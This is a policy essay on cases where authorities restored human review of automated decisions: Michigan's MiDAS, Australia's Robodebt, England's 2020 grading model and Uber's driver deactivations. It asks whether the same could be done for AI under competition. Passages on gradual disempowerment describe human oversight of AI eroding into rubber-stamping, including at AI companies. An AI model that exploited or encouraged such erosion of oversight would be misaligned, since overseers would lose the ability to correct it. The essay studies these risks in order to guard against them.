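# When regulators have restored human checks on automated systems, and whether they could do so for AI

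## What counts as restoring a human check, and why competition might prevent it

Public bodies and companies have let automated systems make many decisions, such as who gets a benefit, which driver loses work and which share trades go through. Regulators, courts, legislatures and governments have sometimes put people back in charge of such decisions. Whether they could do the same for artificial intelligence, which firms and states often adopt because their rivals do, depends partly on how the earlier cases came about.

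From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud and what penalty they owed. In August 2015 the agency stopped this and required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. A settlement in a federal lawsuit later put the change in writing, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state then reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and that claimants had not appealed, and reversed 85% of them, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). (The 93% error rate that people still quote, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)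 In most of the reversed cases the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The computer was bad at judging intent, which a caseworker can ask about.

### Five forms a check can take

A human check is a point at which a person with enough information, time and authority can approve, stop or overturn what an automated system does. A reversal occurs when a regulator, court, legislature or government restores a check that automation had removed. A company may also restore a check on its own initiative, but that does not count as a reversal here.

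The definition excludes nominal checks, which are approval steps that exist on paper but rarely change the outcome. Data protection law makes much the same distinction. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision is solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in it, and special rules apply if it also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the regulator found employers describing their recruitment software as decision support when often nobody had a meaningful part in the decision.

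The simplest way to restore a human check is withdrawal, in which the operator switches the system off and people make the decisions again. This requires fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures still available to take over. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers when it adopted the software may have the authority to withdraw the system but nobody to do the work.

Under an approval rule, the system keeps running but nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it. Michigan chose this form in 2015. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Approval is the easiest arrangement to reduce to a formality, though it sounds like the safest short of withdrawing the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs its strength against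 the drawback that approval becomes rubber-stamping when cases arrive faster than anyone can read them. Baum and Laux still count a person who clicks "approve" on everything as a gate, but not as an overseer.

Michigan's figures also give some reason to doubt that involving a person is enough to prevent wrong findings. Another 22,589 of the old fraud cases had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those when it re-examined them. That rate is only roughly comparable with the 85% for the other cases, since the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest.

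A third form is review on request: the decision takes effect, and a person reviews it if the one affected complains. This meets the definition, since the reviewer can overturn the result, but the remedy comes after the harm and reaches only those who ask. In Michigan, 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period went through appeals, while in 62,784 the claimant never appealed, so about one case in fourteen got this kind of check. Among those who did not appeal, the later review reversed roughly 70% of the findings (combining the two groups above). According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance treats human involvement as meaningful only if a trained person with the relevant data and the power to alter the decision reviews it before it takes effect, in every case. By that test, a right of appeal is still worth having, but the original decision remains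 solely automated.

Monitoring is a fourth form. The system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. On an older scale of automation, they place the change from gate to switch between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The EU's AI Act relies on monitoring for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the Act's overseer should be able to do: spot anomalies, stay alert to the habit of trusting the machine too much, and intervene or reverse, override or disregard the output. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, and they are probably right. But it is hard to keep the switch well prepared, because attention fades when a system mostly works, and the person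 who must take over in an emergency has had little practice.

Finally, an authority can impose automatic limits in place of a person, such as a cap, a threshold or a forced halt. Baum and Laux use a car to illustrate how this differs from the other measures. The car asks the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate). It picks its own route, which the driver may override (a switch). In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene, though someone may have set the distance at which braking starts.

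That last person may not count as a human check. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as human involvement only if someone can inspect the system's behavior and revise the limits while it is in use. They treat them as oversight only if that person is also prepared and in a position to intervene. A limit that nobody revisits is part of the machine's design. It may prevent more harm than a tired supervisor would, but it replaces the human check rather than restoring it.

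### The competition argument

Michigan had no competitors in paying the state's unemployment benefits, but most AI systems will be run by operators that do have competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why that could matter for human checks. It argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people, and that this dependence weakens as machines take over the work.

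If AI systems become better and faster than staff at choosing investments, suppliers and budgets, a firm that insists on strict human oversight will move more slowly than one that cedes control to them. It will lose business, perhaps until it can no longer compete. Investors will also favor ceding control, since a firm can copy software for the price of the computing, while each human expert takes years to train. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a fictional chief executive who tries to bring back human approval and takes hours over deals that her competitors close in minutes. Other firms in the scenario keep their human-in-the-loop policies, but these shrink to metrics on paper. The scenario isn't evidence that this happens, but it shows how competition could reduce a human check to a nominal one without anyone deciding to abolish it.

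Firms and workers who expect a machine to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it. They cut back before the machine is ready, which makes the machine more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It may be the most serious step for reversals, because a regulator could keep all its legal powers and still be unable to return a job to people if too few of them can do it.

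Regulation also lags behind AI. Employers who hire people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, payroll taxes and social security contributions, while Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs. That description was already too strong for Europe when they wrote it, given the AI Act, although legal duties may still take effect late or go unenforced.

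Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their remedies, but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more a firm gains by getting round it. Firms that have grown rich from automation can also spend money on changing the rule. A country that enforces it alone may be overtaken by economies with looser rules, so the remedy depends on international coordination. They see the same rivalry between states in defence and diplomacy as between firms in markets.

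The AI companies themselves are the likeliest place to observe this so far, because they adopt their own systems early and compete hard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people there review only a small subset of the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), usually after other AI systems have made a first pass. There is so much work that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more agents. This fits the argument's first step, but it does not show that the companies would be unable to restore closer review if required to.

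### What a single reversal can prove

The argument about competition has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, competition removes human checks and nobody can put them back for long, so a lasting reversal would contradict it. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this version in their summary, where those who resist the pressure eventually lose their place to those who do not. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes a similar forecast about company boards, arguing that human oversight lasts only while people remain competitive at the task, including monitoring, so its erosion is "just a matter of time". The weak version holds only that competition makes checks expensive and tends to wear them down, which is compatible with a lasting reversal. Kulveit and colleagues seem to settle nearer to this version, since they conclude that intervention is still possible. *Why do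 we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes their gradual scenario altogether.

The strong version is false as a general claim if a regulator has even once restored a real check on a system whose operator had rivals, and the check lasted. Michigan's check was real, but the agency faced no rivals, so the case doesn't test the claim about competing firms. The agency did face financial pressure, as it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. A check that a regulator restored and then lifted a few months later would also be a poor counterexample, because that is roughly what the strong version predicts.

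A single reversal is almost no evidence against the weak version. It shows that someone restored a check on at least one automated system, but not whether this happens with one system in three or one in ten thousand. Famous reversals are also a poor sample, because people write about the systems that somebody reversed (selection on the outcome).

I think people who take comfort from these cases also tend to overlook that it is much easier to take a decision back from a machine that gets it wrong than from one that gets it right, more cheaply, nearly every time. MiDAS was worse than the staff it replaced, or at least bad enough that restoring them was plainly an improvement. Kulveit and colleagues, however, are concerned with systems that do the job better than people.

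### Five conditions that might make a reversal possible

If some reversals succeed and others do not, features of the cases may explain the difference. Five candidates, or enabling conditions, are worth testing.

1. A public monopoly runs the system, so that no rival can take its customers while it slows down to let people decide.
2. The victims are identifiable, which gives lawyers, journalists and legislators particular people with particular losses to point to.
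3. Someone brings a court challenge, and a judge can then demand evidence and order a change that the operator would not have made by choice.
4. The domain moves slowly enough for a person to consider a case before the harm is done, as with a benefit claim and unlike emergency braking.
5. There are no foreign rivals, so a government that insists on a human check does not hand an advantage to another country.

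The fifth may be less fixed than it looks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes military commanders under pressure to replace human operators with faster machines, but it also raises the possibility that each state would want its adversaries to keep people in control of their weapons, which would give rivals something to bargain over.

All five conditions were present in Michigan, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered. The case even casts some doubt on the third, because the agency had changed its practice well before the lawsuit settled. The settlement added a commitment that would be harder to drop.

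To allow comparison, each case description below covers who ran the system, who was harmed, who acted, how long it took, what form the check took, and how durable it was.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran an automated system that private vendors had built. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud, and some lost wages, homes or credit (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). After heavy public criticism, the agency itself restored a human check by requiring trained staff to approve every case. It took 22 months to stop the automatic decisions, and nearly nine years to reach a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the victims. The check was still in force in February 2017, when a federal settlement recorded it, but it is harder to judge how long it lasted after that. By 2024 the state had hired the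 consultancy Deloitte to build a new automated system.

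## Two state systems withdrawn: Australia's Robodebt and England's 2020 exam grades

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped its computer from deciding fraud cases after 22 months. For more than four years Australia used a program called Robodebt to bill people for welfare overpayments that a computer had inferred, and it backed down only when a test case was days from a hearing. England's government dropped a statistical model for awarding school exam grades four days after students received their results. In both countries the state ran the system without rivals, and journalists could find and name victims, so these two conditions can't explain why Australia took so much longer than England.

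### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office holds figures for much longer periods. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Justice Beach (2026) describes how Robodebt, a program of the Department of Human Services, used those figures. The department spread a person's tax office income evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, then compared that with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits office. If the assumed income was higher, the person seemed to have been overpaid.

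In a simplified example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the second half. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these are round numbers, not the real rates). For 13 fortnights the person truthfully reports no earnings and correctly receives A$500, so they owe nothing. But the computer takes the yearly income of A$26,000 from tax office records and spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each, including those without work. Someone earning A$1,000 would have been entitled to only A$50, so the computer finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in all. A 10% penalty, which the department sometimes added, brings the bill to A$6,435.

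Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. Many people claim benefits because their income has just fallen, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on. It also worked badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Whiteford warned about the error in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the department couldn't possibly have made it.

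Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but rarely. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence) later found that they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information to support the result, as the legal magazine LSJ reports. Until 2015, a compliance officer looked into a discrepancy before a debt was declared. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted both the recipient and the employer, according to the Commission's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. A call to the former employer would have cleared the person in the example.

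Robodebt dropped this inquiry and left the recipient to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who failed to do so was charged the amount the computer had calculated. A government would normally have to prove that someone owed it money, but here the average counted as proof until the recipient disproved it. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips that were years old, a problem that community legal centres describe in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Not replying also counted against them, even if the letter had never arrived.

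Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, by Justice Beach's figures, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims affected roughly 100,000 people a year, five times the number of files that officers used to review each year. The scheme could reach so many people because it skipped the officers' slow review.

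### Four years of warnings

According to the Royal Commission's account, which Justice Beach quotes, government lawyers spotted the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law bases payments on what a person actually earned in a fortnight, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for cabinet left out both averaging and the legal risk, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, took it to cabinet without asking why the legal obstacle had disappeared. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

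Critics were attacking the scheme publicly by the end of 2016. The Commission thought it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned it or changed it drastically. Instead, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also reported on the scheme, but the Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced the report. The government kept issuing debts for almost three more years.

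People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which repeatedly refused to accept averaging as proof. But each decision could help only the person who appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest why. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level social security decisions on an accessible platform, and that officials have a system for bringing such decisions to senior staff. Without published decisions, claimants had little to use from earlier wins, and without a system for passing decisions up, the people who could have changed the policy had an excuse for not knowing about them.

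So Robodebt had review on request throughout. In Michigan, this kind of review was weak because few claimants appealed. In Australia, it was also weak because reviewers could repeatedly overturn results without anyone having to change the method that produced them.

### The Amato case and the end of averaging

Individual debts were also too small to be worth a lawsuit, so it took a publicly funded legal service, Victoria Legal Aid, to bring test cases. One of its clients was Deanna Amato, a local government employee. The department claimed A$2,754 from her, wrote to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. It had averaged her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. When officials recalculated the debt, the overpayment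 was A$1.48, as SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* reports.

On 19 November 2019, lawyers filed a class action on behalf of people with such debts. At about the same time, the department announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. ACS's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) places the announcement a week before the Federal Court's orders. On 25 November, with the Amato hearing due the following week, the government conceded in a letter to the court. Justice Davies made orders agreed by both sides on 27 November. The debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, as Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) sets out. The other test case, Masterton, settled after that, according to *Masterton v The Commonwealth (2019, Federal Court)* (2020), by the barristers' chambers List A. Terry Carney,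 a law professor at the University of Sydney, points out in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* (2019) that legal experts had explained three years earlier what was wrong with the scheme.

As in Michigan, officials changed the practice before any court order, but in Australia they did so days before a hearing. The department had lost at the tribunal many times without changing course. A contested Federal Court judgment would have been much harder to ignore, because it could have undone hundreds of thousands of debts at once. The litigation probably forced the decision, even though no judge had to rule on a disputed argument. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a court struck down the fraud-detection system SyRI in 2020.

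Australia restored human checks less explicitly than Michigan did with its approval rule. The Australian department promised that it would no longer accept an average as enough evidence of a debt. In effect, somebody had to find out what a person actually earned in a given fortnight, which had been the officers' job. The change has a solid legal basis, though. The government has conceded that averaging alone can't establish a debt under existing law, so a future minister who wanted the old method back would need parliament to pass a law allowing it.

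### Refunds, the Royal Commission and a second settlement

Undoing the debts took far longer than ending the method. In 2020 the government wrote them off and promised refunds of more than A$720 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved about A$112 million more to settle the class action, an average of under A$300 for each person who had paid.

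The government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission that August. The inquiry made public thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2024 two members of the class asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The parties reached a new agreement in July 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

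The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, A$13.5 million covers legal costs and up to A$60 million covers administration. People who had repaid money on unlawful debts can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show some harm, and anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also newly covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. According to TRT World, the Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

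About 125,000 people had registered when the court approved the settlement, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says it expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, thirteen years after the first debts. Parliament also has to exempt the money from tax and benefit rules, and the Department of Social Services, in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, proposes passing the income tax exemption by mid-2027.

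TRT World puts the total for Robodebt repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, but that seems to include debts the government cancelled and had never collected. The refunds only returned money the government had no right to. Excluding the cancelled debts and the refunds, the loss is about A$660 million, plus the cost of running the scheme.

The Commission's report of July 2023 contained 57 recommendations. The government counted 56 and accepted all of them, in full or in principle, according to Services Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* repeats the Commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". But few of the recommendations would require a person to make or approve a decision. On automation, the Commission asked the government to consider a common legal framework in which people can seek review, departments explain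 in plain language how their automated decision-making works, and outside experts can inspect the rules. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions.

People could already seek a review under Robodebt, so that alone would not have protected them. Publishing the rules might have, since averaging is simple enough that Whiteford saw the flaw as soon as he understood what the department was doing. The Commission came closest to recommending a human check on a smaller matter, the marker that Centrelink keeps on the files of vulnerable people. It recommended that the marker never expire automatically and that staff speak to the person before removing it.

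### England's calculated grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. A levels, which students usually take at 18, mattered most because university places depend on them. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, needed another way to award grades, and the government wanted the national results to follow a similar pattern to other years.

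Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students. By June schools had submitted more than 5 million grades. These were too generous, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The share of A levels at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had based their grades on how students would perform on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out.

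To correct this, Ofqual used a model called Direct Centre Performance ("centre" means a school or college). For each subject at each school, the model predicted the spread of grades by starting from previous years' results and adjusting them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Students then received these grades in the order their teachers had ranked them. If the model predicted two A*s for a class of 20 and the teacher had proposed five, then roughly speaking, the top two students in the ranking got an A* and the next three got an A, however good their work was.

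A student's grade therefore depended on how earlier students at the same school had done. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could lose a grade because the model predicted few top grades there. Ofqual also decided that the model should ignore trends in a school's results, since it thought that rewarding improvement risked being unfair, so a school that had been getting better for years received no credit for it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a critique named after a protest chant, defends using past results to correct for generous grading by teachers. But it objects to tying predicted grades so closely to a school's record when a grade is supposed to reflect an individual's achievement.

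Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current group and the past data, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason, because a handful of earlier results can't reliably predict later ones. But teachers' grades were generous, so students in small classes benefited more from them. Two students with the same work and the same grade from their teachers could get different results because one had more classmates.

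Ofqual said that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, cites a Guardian headline of 13 August 2020 reporting that almost 40% of English students had A-level results downgraded. That figure probably counts grades rather than students, most of whom take several A levels. The two figures are compatible because most of the reductions were by a single grade, but a drop from an A to a B still mattered to a university applicant who needed the A.

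Ofqual had also tested the model on 2019's results, where it could compare predictions with real grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, though up to one in ten could still be two or more grades out. Ofqual considered this accuracy comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, and it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group.

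### Four days in August

A-level results came out on 13 August, and students protested. On 17 August the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, a date recorded in the notice that withdrew Ofqual's earlier *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). The decision also covered GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16, whose results had not yet come out.

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The model could still raise a grade but no longer lower one. In the terms used for Michigan, it was withdrawn in one direction only, and nobody had to review five million grades to do this.

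The authorities also replaced grades they had already issued, which is unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organizations abandon algorithms, found that most of the organizations never revisited the decisions their systems had already made. It gives the A-level grades as an exception, and Australia's refunds are another.

MiDAS and Robodebt made errors that could be proved from records. The English model is a harder case because Ofqual designed it to keep national results comparable from year to year, and it may well have done that better than teachers. Nobody will ever know what the students would have scored. When the government went back to teachers' grades, it accepted a rise in top grades at least as large as the one Ofqual had called implausible. A government can therefore withdraw an automated system even when it outperforms people by its operator's own measure,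 provided that enough people reject the measure. The reversal in England was easier because the government could accept higher grades at no immediate financial cost.

It is impossible to say how long the restored human judgment would have lasted, because Ofqual had built the model for a single summer without exams and officials had no standing system to bring back later.

### What the model left behind

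Even within those few days, the teachers' grades were not quite what they would have been without the algorithm. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, interviewing 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them twice. British exam boards also run international A levels, and in 2020 they used a similar process to grade students in many countries. The Bangladeshi students received their calculated grades on 11 August, and on the 17th the boards announced that nobody would get less than the teacher's grade. All 33 students kept their grades or got better ones.

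But nobody graded the students again from scratch. In the spring, the boards had told teachers to rank their students without ties, however similar two students were, and hadn't explained that the standardization needed this. Every teacher Ehsan and colleagues asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking, but the grades they had given became the final ones. The researchers call this lasting effect an algorithmic imprint, and several interviewees spoke of the algorithm's ghost.

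The process had also changed what the grades measured. Many Bangladeshi students do most of their work in the last month or two before an exam, and few of the schools had kept careful records of earlier coursework. The boards wanted evidence of past performance, so schools replaced the missing records with whatever tests they could arrange, and some students worked through up to ten years of old papers for each subject. Teachers usually mark practice exams harshly to make students work, and many assumed that the algorithm would adjust for this. Withdrawing the algorithm didn't correct any of these distortions. On results day the students blamed their teachers, the only people they could reach, and one teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours.

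These findings have limits. The researchers interviewed people who had reason to be angry, a year or more after the events, and in the second round they introduced the idea of an imprint before asking for reflections on it. Nobody compared the grades with ones given without a ranking, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may also have been smaller in England, where schools probably had better records. Ofqual had another reason for the ranking, since research suggests that teachers judge students more accurately against one another than on an absolute scale. Still, English teachers had to rank their students too, and their grades also became final without a second look.

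When human judgment is restored, the people who take over may be working from material they prepared for the automated system. Robodebt left a similar problem. The new settlement has a category for people whose averaged debts officials later recalculated using better evidence. Some of them did owe money, but the government found this out only because an unlawful calculation had selected them.

### Why one took days and the other years

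Both systems affected many people, but in England they all found out on the same morning. Schools knew the date in advance and reporters were ready for it. University applicants already had their teachers' estimates, so they could see at once that something had lowered their grades. Robodebt reached about 8,000 new people a month across Australia, and to each of them the debt looked like a private problem with the benefits office. Many had no way of telling that it had been calculated from an average. To learn that the method was at fault, they had to find other people with the same problem, which took years and the work of reporters and lawyers.

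The students also met with more sympathy than the welfare recipients. Most people accept that a student who missed an exam because of a pandemic has done nothing wrong. Morrison, however, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and according to the Royal Commission the government often mentioned honest mistakes together with fraud. Michigan's claimants faced similar suspicion. It isn't enough, then, for victims to be identifiable, because officials can know exactly who they are and still believe that they deserve it.

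Delay made the political problem worse in Australia and would have done so in England. There, universities were about to fill their places, so the government had to decide within days; a correction in October would have come too late for many students. Robodebt had no such deadline. Each month it continued, it brought in money the budget already counted on and added to what the government would have to repay if it admitted the error. The officials who could have stopped it in 2017 would also have had to explain why they had started it, and by 2019 the minister who had taken the proposal to cabinet was prime minister.

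England could withdraw its system quickly because it had a ready alternative. The exam boards already held five million grades from teachers because the model needed them. Australia had no comparable alternative. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to review 433,000 people in the old way.

That doesn't explain Australia's delay, because the government could have stopped sending the bills without doing all that work first, as it eventually did. A missing fallback is a serious obstacle when the task has to go on, as it does when students need grades or patients need diagnoses, but debt recovery could wait. The government probably kept Robodebt going because of the money and the embarrassment of ending it, and stopped only when it faced a court date.

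The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. Michigan's slow reversal fits the same pattern, though, since its agency was also short of money and pursuing people it suspected of fraud. England was the only one of the three to reverse quickly, and the only one whose system still depended on human judgment for its inputs. If schools had spent ten years letting software assess their students, England would have had no teachers' grades to return to on the fourth day.

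## Automatic suspension and dismissal of drivers: Uber in Europe

Michigan, Australia and England could each switch off an automated system without losing users to a competitor, but Uber competes for passengers and drivers with companies such as Bolt. The Dutch data protection authority says that between 2018 and 2022 Uber let software block European drivers from their accounts without human involvement. Both Uber and the authority say this has stopped. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the practice, and Uber has appealed.

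### How a driver lost an account

According to the trade news site PPC Land, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them, and acted when either measure crossed a threshold. It temporarily suspended accounts flagged for suspected fraud and permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. In both cases, the driver's income from Uber stopped before anyone had looked at the case.

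Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Like the fraud findings in Michigan, both depend on what the person intended. A driver may take a long route to cheat the passenger or to avoid a closed road, and the quickest way to find out is often to ask the driver.

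Nobody has published an error rate for these decisions in Europe. The nearest figure comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers (people who get their work through an app) in Texas. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of them said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests that wrong deactivations are common, but the workers were describing their own cases, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Deactivation for low ratings is also harder to call an error than deactivation over a false accusation of fraud, because passengers did give those ratings and the dispute is about whether someone should lose their living over them.

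### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may use software to score its drivers, but it breaks this rule if the software closes a driver's account based on the score with no person involved in the decision, unless one of three exceptions applies.

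The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. So review on request is sometimes enough under Article 22.

Readers of the Uber decision have drawn different lessons from it on this point. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), advises companies to keep a human available for people who feel that the automation has treated them unfairly. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, wanted more than that: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Verdier's version is the safer one for a platform to follow, because the exceptions fit account closures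 badly. Uber says that people already review permanent closures, so it could hardly argue that closing accounts without them is necessary. Consent is doubtful too when a driver who refuses it may lose the work. (Britain has since loosened its own version of the rule, though it still requires a way to get human review.)

An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if the person reviewing it approves everything. European regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, and in 2025 the Dutch authority proposed guidance that would also require reviewers to use that authority when a case calls for it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding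 whether to offer a contract. This applies even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

To use the right, people also have to know they have it. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much human involvement is enough when it ruled on Uber and a smaller competitor, Ola, on 4 April 2023. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers get their data, supported them. Several of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud.

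Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious behavior, and that a specialist risk team then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it, calling the human part "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

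The court therefore examined what the reviewers could find out and do, and didn't accept that having them was enough. This is close to distinguishing a real human check from a nominal one. The court also left it to Uber to show that its reviewers did real work, which is sensible because drivers can't know what happened inside the risk team. But it set no minimum standard for a review. It didn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case, or how to tell whether a team that agrees with the software 99% of the time is checking good software carefully or just approving its decisions.

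The Ola case concerned penalties short of dismissal. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings, scored them for the likelihood of fraud, and built earnings profiles that affected which rides they were offered. The court also treated these as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain them. In a third judgment, it ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated rides and set fares.

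An order to explain decisions is weaker than an order to put a person in charge of them, and even this order was hard to enforce. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not told two of the drivers enough about the decisions to dismiss them, and Uber owed €584,000 in penalties.

### The French complaint and the fine

A second case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Ligue added to the complaint in 2021. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads the investigation, so the case went to the Dutch authority. It opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

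CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the French authority worked with the Dutch one on the inspections, the evidence and the draft decision. The same complaint had already led to two other Dutch fines, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The decision on automated deactivation is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it on 21 August.

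The authority found that Uber's temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and its temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, were automated decisions under Article 22 because no human took part in them. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. It hasn't published how many drivers the decisions affected or how it divided the fine between the two findings. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

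### Uber's reply and the state of the appeal

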